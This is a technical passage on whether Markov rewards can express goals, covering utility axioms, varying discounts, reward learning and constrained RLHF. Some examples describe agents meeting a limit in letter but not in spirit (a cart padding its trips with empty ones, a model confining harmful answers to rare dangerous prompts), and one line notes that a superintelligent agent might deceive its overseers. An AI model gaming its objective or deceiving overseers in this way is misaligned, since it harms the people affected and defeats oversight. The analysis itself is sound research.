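The outcomes here are whole trajectories, so the theorem gives a utility for each trajectory and averages those utilities, but it does not give a reward for each step. Two trajectories that differ only in their last transition may have unrelated utilities.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four axioms are enough. When the reward for each step is the increase in utility that the step brings, the rewards add up to the utility of the trajectory. But as Bowling and colleagues point out, an agent would have to remember the whole history to calculate such a reward. A reward that depends only on the latest transition requires another axiom.

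### From trajectories to rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom called memorylessness. Let t be a transition, and let t·L be the lottery L with t placed in front of every trajectory. For any L and M that start where t ends, the axiom requires L ≿ M exactly when t·L ≿ t·M. A courier who prefers the safe round to the gamble must still prefer it after a profitable morning. The proof that this produces rewards has five steps:

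1. The first four axioms give a utility u. Adding a constant makes u zero for the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens.
2. Pick a transition t and let v(L) = u(t·L), the utility of L when t comes first. Like u, v is an average over the trajectories in the lottery.
3. By memorylessness, u and v rank the lotteries that can follow t in the same way.
4. Two utilities with the same ranking can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Call them m(t) and r(t), so that u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L).
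5. Apply this equation to each transition in turn. For three transitions, u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃).

The function r is a Markov reward, and m plays the part of the discount factor.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already reached a similar equation by comparing "prospects", which pair a starting state with a policy. Pitis avoids preferences between trajectories alone because a trajectory that missed a dangerous region doesn't show what the agent would have done there. The main extra axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that taking an action not change how the agent ranks its plans for afterwards. The later theorem about work and play also assumes this axiom. Another axiom ensures that the distant future eventually stops mattering.

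Bowling and colleagues use an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, which states the discount directly. For γ(t) = 0.9, it requires indifference between two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 10/19, or B at once with probability 9/19
- t followed by B with probability 10/19, or A at once with probability 9/19

Putting t first reduces the importance of what follows to 90 per cent, and the slightly higher probability makes up for it exactly. For a general γ(t), the probabilities are 1/(1+γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1+γ(t)). In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes

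u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)),

and choosing the empty history for B gives the same equation as in step 4. If γ(t) could be any positive number, this axiom would be equivalent to memorylessness, given the other four.

| Work | What the preferences compare | Extra axiom | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Starting states with policies | Dynamic consistency | Positive, and sometimes above 1 |
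| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Positive |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 |

### Why the discount varies

In all three theorems, the discount may differ from one transition to the next, because step 4 of the proof compares u with a new utility separately for each transition, and no axiom relates one transition's discount to another's. The preferences determine each discount. For example, if making a transition twice in a row is worth 1.9 times as much as making it once, its discount is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this in an algorithm that constructs the rewards and discounts from comparisons between lotteries.

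A varying discount factor is often natural. When an episode ends, nothing later counts, so the last transition has a discount factor of 0. If some actions take an hour and others a day, an agent that discounts by 1 per cent an hour needs a factor of 0.99 for the short actions and 0.79 for the long ones.

Pitis gives an example that no constant discount fits. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. Jumping down from the middle path is worth 80, or 70 if the agent first takes one more step along it. From the high path, jumping down twice is worth 70, or 60 after one more step.

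With a constant discount factor of 0.9, each step on the middle path must have a reward of −2, because −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70. Staying there forever is then worth −20. Each step on the high path must have a reward of −3, because −3 + 0.9 × 70 = 60, so staying there forever is worth −30. Staying on the middle path should be worth 50 less than staying on the high path, but it is worth 10 more. It is also worth 10 more at every other constant discount factor.

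Separate discounts remove the conflict. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of 7/8 give the right values for both staying and jumping. On the high path, a reward of 25 and a discount of 1/2 do the same.

The constant discount does get the best policy right, which is to jump down to the low path as soon as possible. Pitis proves that this is always possible. Whatever constant γ below 1 the designer picks, the reward

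R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

makes the same policy optimal and gives it the right value in every state. Here U* is the utility of acting optimally, after taking action a in the first expression. So a constant discount can distort only the ranking of policies that are not optimal, although, as the loafer showed, that ranking matters when training stops early.

A translation can also replace varying discounts with a constant discount γ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a chance of the run ending has the same effect as discounting. If γ is 0.9 and each step on the high path ends the run with probability 4/9, the future is weighted by 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2, as required. But this changes the environment, and it works only if none of the original discounts exceeds γ. Pitis allows individual discounts above 1, arguing that an agent needn't assign a value to impossible trajectories, such as a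 chess game in which the same opening move repeats forever.

### How to compare endless futures

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues also allows a discount of exactly 1, which the comparison of the 17 formalisms excludes from its definition of Markov reward. Undiscounted sums can grow without bound, so Bowling and colleagues need a rule for comparing policies. Under their rule, one policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over histories so far is always the better one. Abel and Ho call this rule natural but only one of several choices.

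The choice of rule affects goals that concern the long run. The goal "never leave the room" satisfies the axioms, with a reward of −1 and a discount of 0 for leaving, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 1 for staying. After n steps, a robot that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step is less likely to have left than one that leaves with probability 0.01, so the rule ranks the first robot higher. LTL ranks them equally because both eventually leave with probability 1. Discounted rewards failed only because they could not produce such ties, so they no longer fail under this rule.

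Limit-average reward changes in a similar way. If one policy has a higher average than another, its total is eventually higher too. But if choosing the first of two doors earns a reward of 1 and the rewards are otherwise the same, the policy that chooses it stays ahead by 1 forever. The rule compares totals, so it prefers that policy even though the averages are equal.

### Which goals break which axioms

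Most of the goals that Markov rewards could not express in earlier sections break a particular axiom.

| Goal | Axiom it breaks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Route A on at least half the runs | Independence | Always A ties with a coin toss between A and B, but if each gives way to B half the time, only the first still passes |
| Be unpredictable at rock, paper, scissors | Independence | Rock ties with paper, but a coin toss between them is better than either |
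| Keep the expected cost within 0.5 | Independence and continuity | Mixing can bring a costly action within the limit |
| Never risk a crash for any gain | Continuity | No mixture of a delivery and a crash is exactly as good as staying parked |
| A different colour on each shelf | The extra axiom | Whether red or blue is better depends on the colour of the last box |

The constrained goal in the earlier choice between a, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and b, which has neither, violates both independence and continuity. Option b is better than a because a breaks the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with b, then b is unchanged, with a reward of 0, but a becomes a coin toss between a and b, which meets the limit and has an expected reward of 0.5. The preference reverses, which violates independence. Continuity fails because the coin toss is better than b and b is better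 than a, but any mixture of the coin toss with a breaks the limit and is worse than b. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with four histories.

For the shelves, let A be a blue box on the right and B a red one. The owner prefers A after a red box on the left, and B after a blue one. Temporal γ-indifference rules this out because γ(t) is never negative, so a first transition can shrink the difference between A and B but can't reverse it. Varying the discount doesn't help either, because the policy improvement theorem still holds as long as every discount is below 1, and so does the earlier proof that ab and ba can't both be better than aa and bb.

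Enlarging the state fixes this kind of failure. Pitis's general method merges two histories into one state if they end in the same environment state and the agent ranks all future plans the same way after both. In the shelves example, the agent then has to remember only the colour of the last box. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a similar construction for problems with a fixed number of steps, and proves that it adds the least memory that lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time. Haskell's agent can also evaluate risk by rules other than averaging, so its preferences needn't reduce to a reward even in the larger state.

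Goals that penalise variance may break more than one axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the failure to the extra axiom, and a Markov reward can produce this policy if the state records what the agent first received. But the goal also breaks independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a sure 1 scores 1, a sure 0 scores 0, and a coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. Independence requires the coin toss to rank above a sure 0, because a sure 1 does. No Markov reward can reproduce this ranking of lotteries, even with a larger state.

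### Are the excluded goals irrational?

If the axioms describe rationality, then it is not a flaw that Markov rewards can't express goals that violate them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the independence axiom with a thought experiment. Suppose you choose between lotteries A and B, but a coin decides whether you get your choice or C, and it has already landed where you can't see it. Your choice matters only if the coin gives you what you chose, so you should choose whichever of A and B you prefer.

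Bowling and colleagues add a weaker principle, sequential consistency, which they find much harder to reject. Under this principle, the best way to continue from a history shouldn't depend on what would have happened after a different history. Constrained goals violate even this principle. In Szepesvári's example with two starting states, how often the agent should move right when it starts on the left depends on how often it would have started on the right.

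They also reply to the objection that people break the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in experiments. A person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that the goal is irrational.

Fairness is a harder case. Suppose ten parcels must all go to one of two wards, and the hospital has no reason to favour either. Many people would think it better to toss a coin than to pick ward 1. Independence rules this out, because if the two deliveries are equally good, a coin toss between them is as good as each. A defender of the axiom can answer that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over, so the history should include the draw. Preferences over these fuller histories can satisfy the axioms. But this enlarges the state, and the same change would admit many other preferences that the axioms were supposed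 to exclude.

Safety limits on an average are also reasonable when the same policy runs on many machines. In a hospital with a thousand carts, the actual average number of collisions per cart will be close to the expected number. The hidden-coin argument assumes that only the outcome of one run matters, which isn't true for the owner of a fleet.

The case for unpredictability as a goal in itself is weaker. A burglar may learn a guard's habits, but transitions in an MDP don't depend on the agent's action probabilities, so a designer who wants an unpredictable guard has to add entropy to the goal. If the model included the burglar's reactions, the designer could reward only catching burglars, and unpredictability would be a means of catching them.

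Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, dispute the axioms on biological grounds. They argue that an animal's drives are constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise, because its temperature and acidity have lethal limits. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget, which breaks independence only if that budget limits expected risk. But a lethal limit applies to each life separately, and an animal whose state includes its temperature can respect such a limit without breaking independence.

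They also argue that completeness fails, because evolution produces organisms for different niches and no fact settles whether grass is better than grasshoppers. But an individual animal might still be able to compare any two of its own possible futures. Chang and Aumann object more directly that a person can't always compare two options, and Bowling and colleagues give the example of justice and mercy.

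Other researchers design for goals outside the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) expresses an agent's mission as a reward and the norms it must obey as a logical constraint.

An agent also loses more without independence than without continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity and keep the recursion from step 4, except that rewards become vectors and discounts become matrices. The matrices let higher-priority components affect lower-priority ones, but not the reverse. They say independence is why lexicographic goals, which satisfy it, guarantee a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, while constrained goals, which violate it, do not. They cite a 2024 result by Colaço Carr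 and colleagues that a slightly weaker form of independence is enough to guarantee such a policy in tree-shaped environments.

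## Why does the choice matter for specifying what an agent should do?

Many reasonable goals, such as a limit on an average, violate the axioms behind Markov rewards, but most learning software accepts only a single reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* describes discounted Markov reward as the current default for specifying AI systems' goals, but says it is not obviously the right choice. A designer whose goal doesn't fit usually writes a reward that seems close to it. That reward may produce good behaviour in the environment where the designer tests it, but very different behaviour if that environment changes slightly.

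### A limit replaced by a penalty

Suppose a hospital cart chooses on each trip between a quiet corridor and a shortcut through a ward. The shortcut saves 4 minutes but always wakes a patient. The hospital wants to save as much time as possible while waking patients on at most 10 per cent of trips. The best policy is to take the shortcut at random on 10 per cent of trips.

The designer instead gives a reward of 1 for each minute saved and subtracts 5 for each patient woken. If the cart takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward is (4 − 5)p, so the best policy never takes it. In tests the cart wakes nobody, so the penalty seems to work.

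Then building work lengthens the corridor, and the shortcut saves 6 minutes. The expected reward is now (6 − 5)p, so the best policy takes the shortcut every time. The cart wakes a patient on every trip, ten times as often as the limit allows, although nobody changed the value of a minute or the penalty. A rise in the time saved from 4.99 to 5.01 minutes would have had the same effect. Under the original limit, the best policy still takes the shortcut on 10 per cent of trips, however much time it saves.

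A larger penalty only changes where the jump occurs, and it can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the patients sleep soundly enough that the shortcut wakes somebody only one time in 20. The limit would then allow the cart to take the shortcut on every trip. But the expected penalty of 5 is more than the 4 minutes saved, so the cart never takes it.

One remedy is to apply the penalty after averaging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which presents a training method for language models, penalises only the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit. If the shortcut saves g minutes and always wakes a patient, the cart's score becomes

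gp − λ max(p − 0.1, 0).

When λ is larger than g, the score rises until p reaches 0.1 and falls after that, so the best policy is the one the hospital wants. The table shows how often the best policy takes the shortcut.

| Time saved | Limit of 10% | Penalty of 5 per patient | Penalty of 5 on the excess | Penalty of 10 on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 minutes | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

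The new score is a non-linear function of two expected returns, so it isn't a Markov reward. Its weight still has to be large enough. If expected rewards lie between 0 and R_max and some policy meets the limit, a weight of R_max/ε keeps the best policy's excess over the limit at or below ε, because that policy must score at least as well as one that meets the limit, so its penalty can't exceed R_max. For the cart, an R_max of 6 and a tolerance of one percentage point give a weight of 600. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a moderate fixed weight in practice, which gives a looser guarantee.

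### Learning a goal from people

People who can't write a reward function can often say which of two attempts at a task is better. In reward learning, a program fits a reward function to such judgements. Subramani and colleagues point out that many of these methods implicitly assume a Markov reward, because their reward models take a transition as input and return a number. One of their examples is a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

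If the goal isn't a Markov reward, more data doesn't help. Suppose the shelf robot starts at the left shelf and puts down two boxes. Judges compare runs that have two colours with runs that have one, and they prefer two colours 90 per cent of the time. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability of preferring run A to run B as

1/(1 + e^(G(B) − G(A))),

where G is the return under the reward that the program is fitting.

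Let x be how much the return rises if the second box is blue instead of red. Fitting the judges' preference for red-blue over red-red raises x, while fitting their preference for blue-red over blue-blue lowers it. If both comparisons are equally common, the best fit is x = 0. The same reasoning applies to the first box, so even with unlimited data the program learns that all four runs are equally good. It predicts 50 per cent for every comparison, although the judges clearly prefer runs with two colours.

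An uneven sample gives a more misleading result. If red-blue appears in three times as many comparisons as blue-red, the best-fitting reward gives red-blue a 70 per cent chance of beating a run with one colour, and blue-red only a 30 per cent chance. An agent trained on this reward always puts red on the left. The reward ranks blue-red last, although the judges like it as much as red-blue.

A designer can check for this problem by comparing the model's accuracy with how consistently the judges answer. If the judges are consistent but the model does little better than chance, the model may lack information, such as the colour of the last box.

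Other methods, known as inverse reinforcement learning, infer a reward from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what these methods can recover from unlimited data. Many rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may not identify the right one. These methods also need a model of how people act on their goals. The three most common models all assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural research suggests that people often violate both assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

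Learning the model of behaviour along with the reward doesn't easily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if a program learns both from the same data and favours the simplest combination, some unsatisfactory solutions will always fit the data.

These difficulties arise even when the person has a Markov reward. Suppose instead that a porter pushes the hospital cart and follows the 10 per cent limit. A program models the porter as valuing each minute saved at 1 and choosing the shortcut with odds of e^d, where d is the shortcut's advantage in reward. The observed odds are 1 to 9, so d is about −2.2. Since the shortcut saves 4 minutes, the program infers a penalty of 6.2 for waking a patient.

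This reward fits the data perfectly, but it implies that the porter's trips through the ward are mistakes. If the shortcut later saves 7 minutes, an agent that maximises the inferred reward will always take it, whereas the porter will still take it on 10 per cent of trips. Watching the porter in both situations would reveal the error, because the porter's behaviour in the second would imply a penalty of 9.2. Skalse and Abate mention that combining several environments can also reduce the number of rewards that fit.

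Subramani and colleagues found only preliminary work on learning reward machines, LTL formulas and average rewards, and they call for more research. A wider choice of formalisms would also make it harder to identify the goal. The porter's behaviour in the first situation could come from a limit, from an entropy bonus, or from a dislike of the ward combined with occasional mistakes, so a program that allows for all three needs more varied data to distinguish them.

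### What language models are trained to maximise

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a program fits a reward model r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x, and further training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. To stop it from changing too much, developers add a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the version before this training. The objective is the expected value of

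r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The KL-penalised objective fits Subramani and colleagues' definition of a regularised objective, which requires the extra term to be the same function of the action probabilities in every state. The KL penalty itself varies with the state, because the reference model's response probabilities depend on the prompt. But the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the penalty splits into two parts. The average of −β log π is β times the entropy, which is the same function in every state. The other part, β log π_ref(y|x), depends only on the prompt and the response, so it can be part of the reward. The KL penalty is therefore equivalent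 to an entropy bonus with a different reward, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. An entropy bonus that applied only to certain prompts could not be rewritten this way.

The reward model scores the whole response, so it can reward patterns within a response, including "exclusive or". It is less suited to goals that concern many responses together. Suppose users ask the model to toss a coin, and the reference model answers "heads" 70 per cent of the time. Judges have no reason to prefer either answer, so both get the same reward, and the trained model still answers "heads" 70 per cent of the time.

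Some developers train with constraints. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm below a limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the problem as a constrained MDP.

The KL penalty makes this problem easier than an ordinary constrained MDP. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that it comes down to finding one number, the weight λ on the cost c. For a given λ, the best policy is

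π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β).

Each λ has only one best policy, so the ties behind the scalarisation fallacy don't occur. With the right λ, maximising the combined reward solves the constrained problem.

A fixed λ can still be fragile. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives an example with two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and the second 0, but a safety constraint allows the model to give the first at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference model gives it exactly 30 per cent of the time, which is also the best constrained policy. The table shows how often the model gives the first response if the designer uses a fixed weight instead. The example has β = 0.05, and the last column is for a stronger KL penalty.

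| Weight λ | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 34% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 5% | 26% |

With the KL penalty, the model's behaviour changes continuously rather than jumping as the cart's does, but at β = 0.05 it still changes quickly. If the first response's reward rose from 1 to 1.1 and λ stayed at 1, the model would give that response 76 per cent of the time. A method that adjusts λ during training can respond to such a change only until training ends. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* uses the example to illustrate an "optimistic" way of updating the policy and λ together, similar to the one Moskovitz and colleagues developed to stop training from oscillating.

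A limit on expected harm also does not restrict where the harm occurs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its method enforces safety on average, not for each response. If one prompt in 100 asks for something dangerous, a model could answer every such prompt harmfully and still keep its overall rate of harmful responses at 1 per cent. Preventing this would require separate limits for different kinds of prompt, or a rule that applies to every response.

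Other developers add several rewards together with fixed weights. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language-model agents that search for documents before they answer a question. The main reward is F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer matches the correct one. The second, also from 0 to 1, measures progress in finding the right documents and has a weight of 0.25. A perfect answer therefore always earns more than a completely wrong one. But when two answers have closer F1 scores, the worse one can earn more. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 and full retrieval progress earns 0.75, while one with an F1 of 0.6 and no progress earns 0.6.

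The researchers chose this weight after trying several on saved trajectories, with a main sample of 3,840. They counted how often the second reward reversed the order of two answers with different F1 scores. They also counted how often it changed whether a trajectory scored above or below its group's average, which determines whether training makes the trajectory more or less likely. The second reward also gives the agent something to learn from when all the answers in a group have the same F1. Testing weights on saved trajectories can catch a bad choice before training starts, but an agent may later find ways to earn the second reward that don't appear in those trajectories.

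### Is reward enough?

The dispute about single rewards extends to intelligence in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They distinguish this claim from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can represent. Their own claim is about the abilities an agent develops in pursuing any one of those goals. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and stop others from stealing them.

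Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers set separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, and found them very hard to combine. AlphaZero learned these skills together because it needed all of them to win. Silver and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of reward may matter little for producing intelligence. In their example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting corporation.

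In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) see the same example as a warning. They compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that an agent should have a separate reward for each objective, partly so that its goal can include safety and ethics.

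One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can't reach every good compromise. In the earlier example of a hospital cart serving two wards, route a takes ten parcels to one ward, route b takes ten to the other, and route c takes four to each. No positive weights make c score higher than both a and b. But tossing a coin between a and b delivers an expected five parcels to each ward, which is better than c for both. The argument therefore applies when the policy has to be deterministic or when every trip has to serve both wards, but not when only expected totals matter.

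Their argument about changing priorities doesn't depend on this. Suppose the cart's designer gives ward 1 twice the weight of ward 2, so that the three routes are worth 20, 10 and 12. If the designer later swapped the weights, an agent that had learned only these totals couldn't work out the routes' new values. An agent that had learned the deliveries to each ward separately could immediately calculate them as 10, 20 and 12. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent prepare policies for many trade-offs, so that an overseer can choose one, review the results and switch to another. They accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers.

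Each side considers its own approach more general. Sutton remarked in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases, and argue that a solution to the general problem will also solve those. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

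The theorems about policy orderings support Vamplew and colleagues when the environment is fixed. However, Silver and colleagues allow the environment, including its reward signal, to depend on the whole history. Such a reward can express risk aversion, as they say, and the shelf owner's wish for two colours. It still can't express a limit on an expected cost or make an unpredictable policy the only optimal one.

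The two papers also aim to explain different things. AlphaZero is good evidence that a simple reward can produce sophisticated abilities, but winning was also what its designers wanted. Nobody wants a corporation that only collects pebbles. If a simple reward is enough to make an agent highly capable, a mistake in the reward becomes more dangerous.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will come to learn mainly from their own experience. In a passage quoted in the critical essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they accept that a single reward signal doesn't at first seem suitable for a general-purpose AI that people can steer. They suggest that a neural network could calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and environment, so that the reward can change with the user's wishes. The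 agent would still receive one number at a time, but users could correct how it is calculated. Whether this works depends on how well the network learns what users want, so the problems of reward learning remain.

### What a richer formalism costs

A designer who chooses a more expressive formalism may end up with a goal that the agent can't learn reliably. Training may never settle, as Moskovitz and colleagues found with their walker. For an LTL goal such as "never leave the room", no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee. A roughly correct penalty may lead to better behaviour than an exact limit that training often misses.

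Complicated goals are also harder to check. A hospital manager can understand a penalty of 5 minutes for each patient woken and disagree with it, but would struggle to review a reward machine with 1,024 states. On the other hand, a single reward can require answers that nobody has. The hospital may want patients woken on at most one trip in ten without knowing how many minutes a patient's sleep is worth. Vamplew and colleagues expect that specifying several rewards will usually be easier than combining everything that matters into one.

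Even when a formalism can express the right goal, the designer may specify it incorrectly. Suppose the cart's sensor detects only half of the patients it wakes. Under the 10 per cent limit, the cart takes the shortcut on 20 per cent of trips, twice as often as it should. Under the penalty of 5, the average penalty per patient woken is only 2.5, which is less than the 4 minutes saved, so the cart takes the shortcut every time. Language models have the same problem when a learned cost model misses some kinds of harm. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists overfitting and poor performance on data unlike the training data among the known weaknesses of learned rewards. A method that learns a cost model as well as a reward model has two models that can fail in these ways.

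The limit may also apply to the wrong quantity. If the cart can decide when to make a trip, it can make nine empty trips through the quiet corridor for every trip through the ward. The empty trips let it meet the 10 per cent limit exactly, but they don't reduce the number of patients it wakes. The hospital would have done better to limit the number of patients woken each night.
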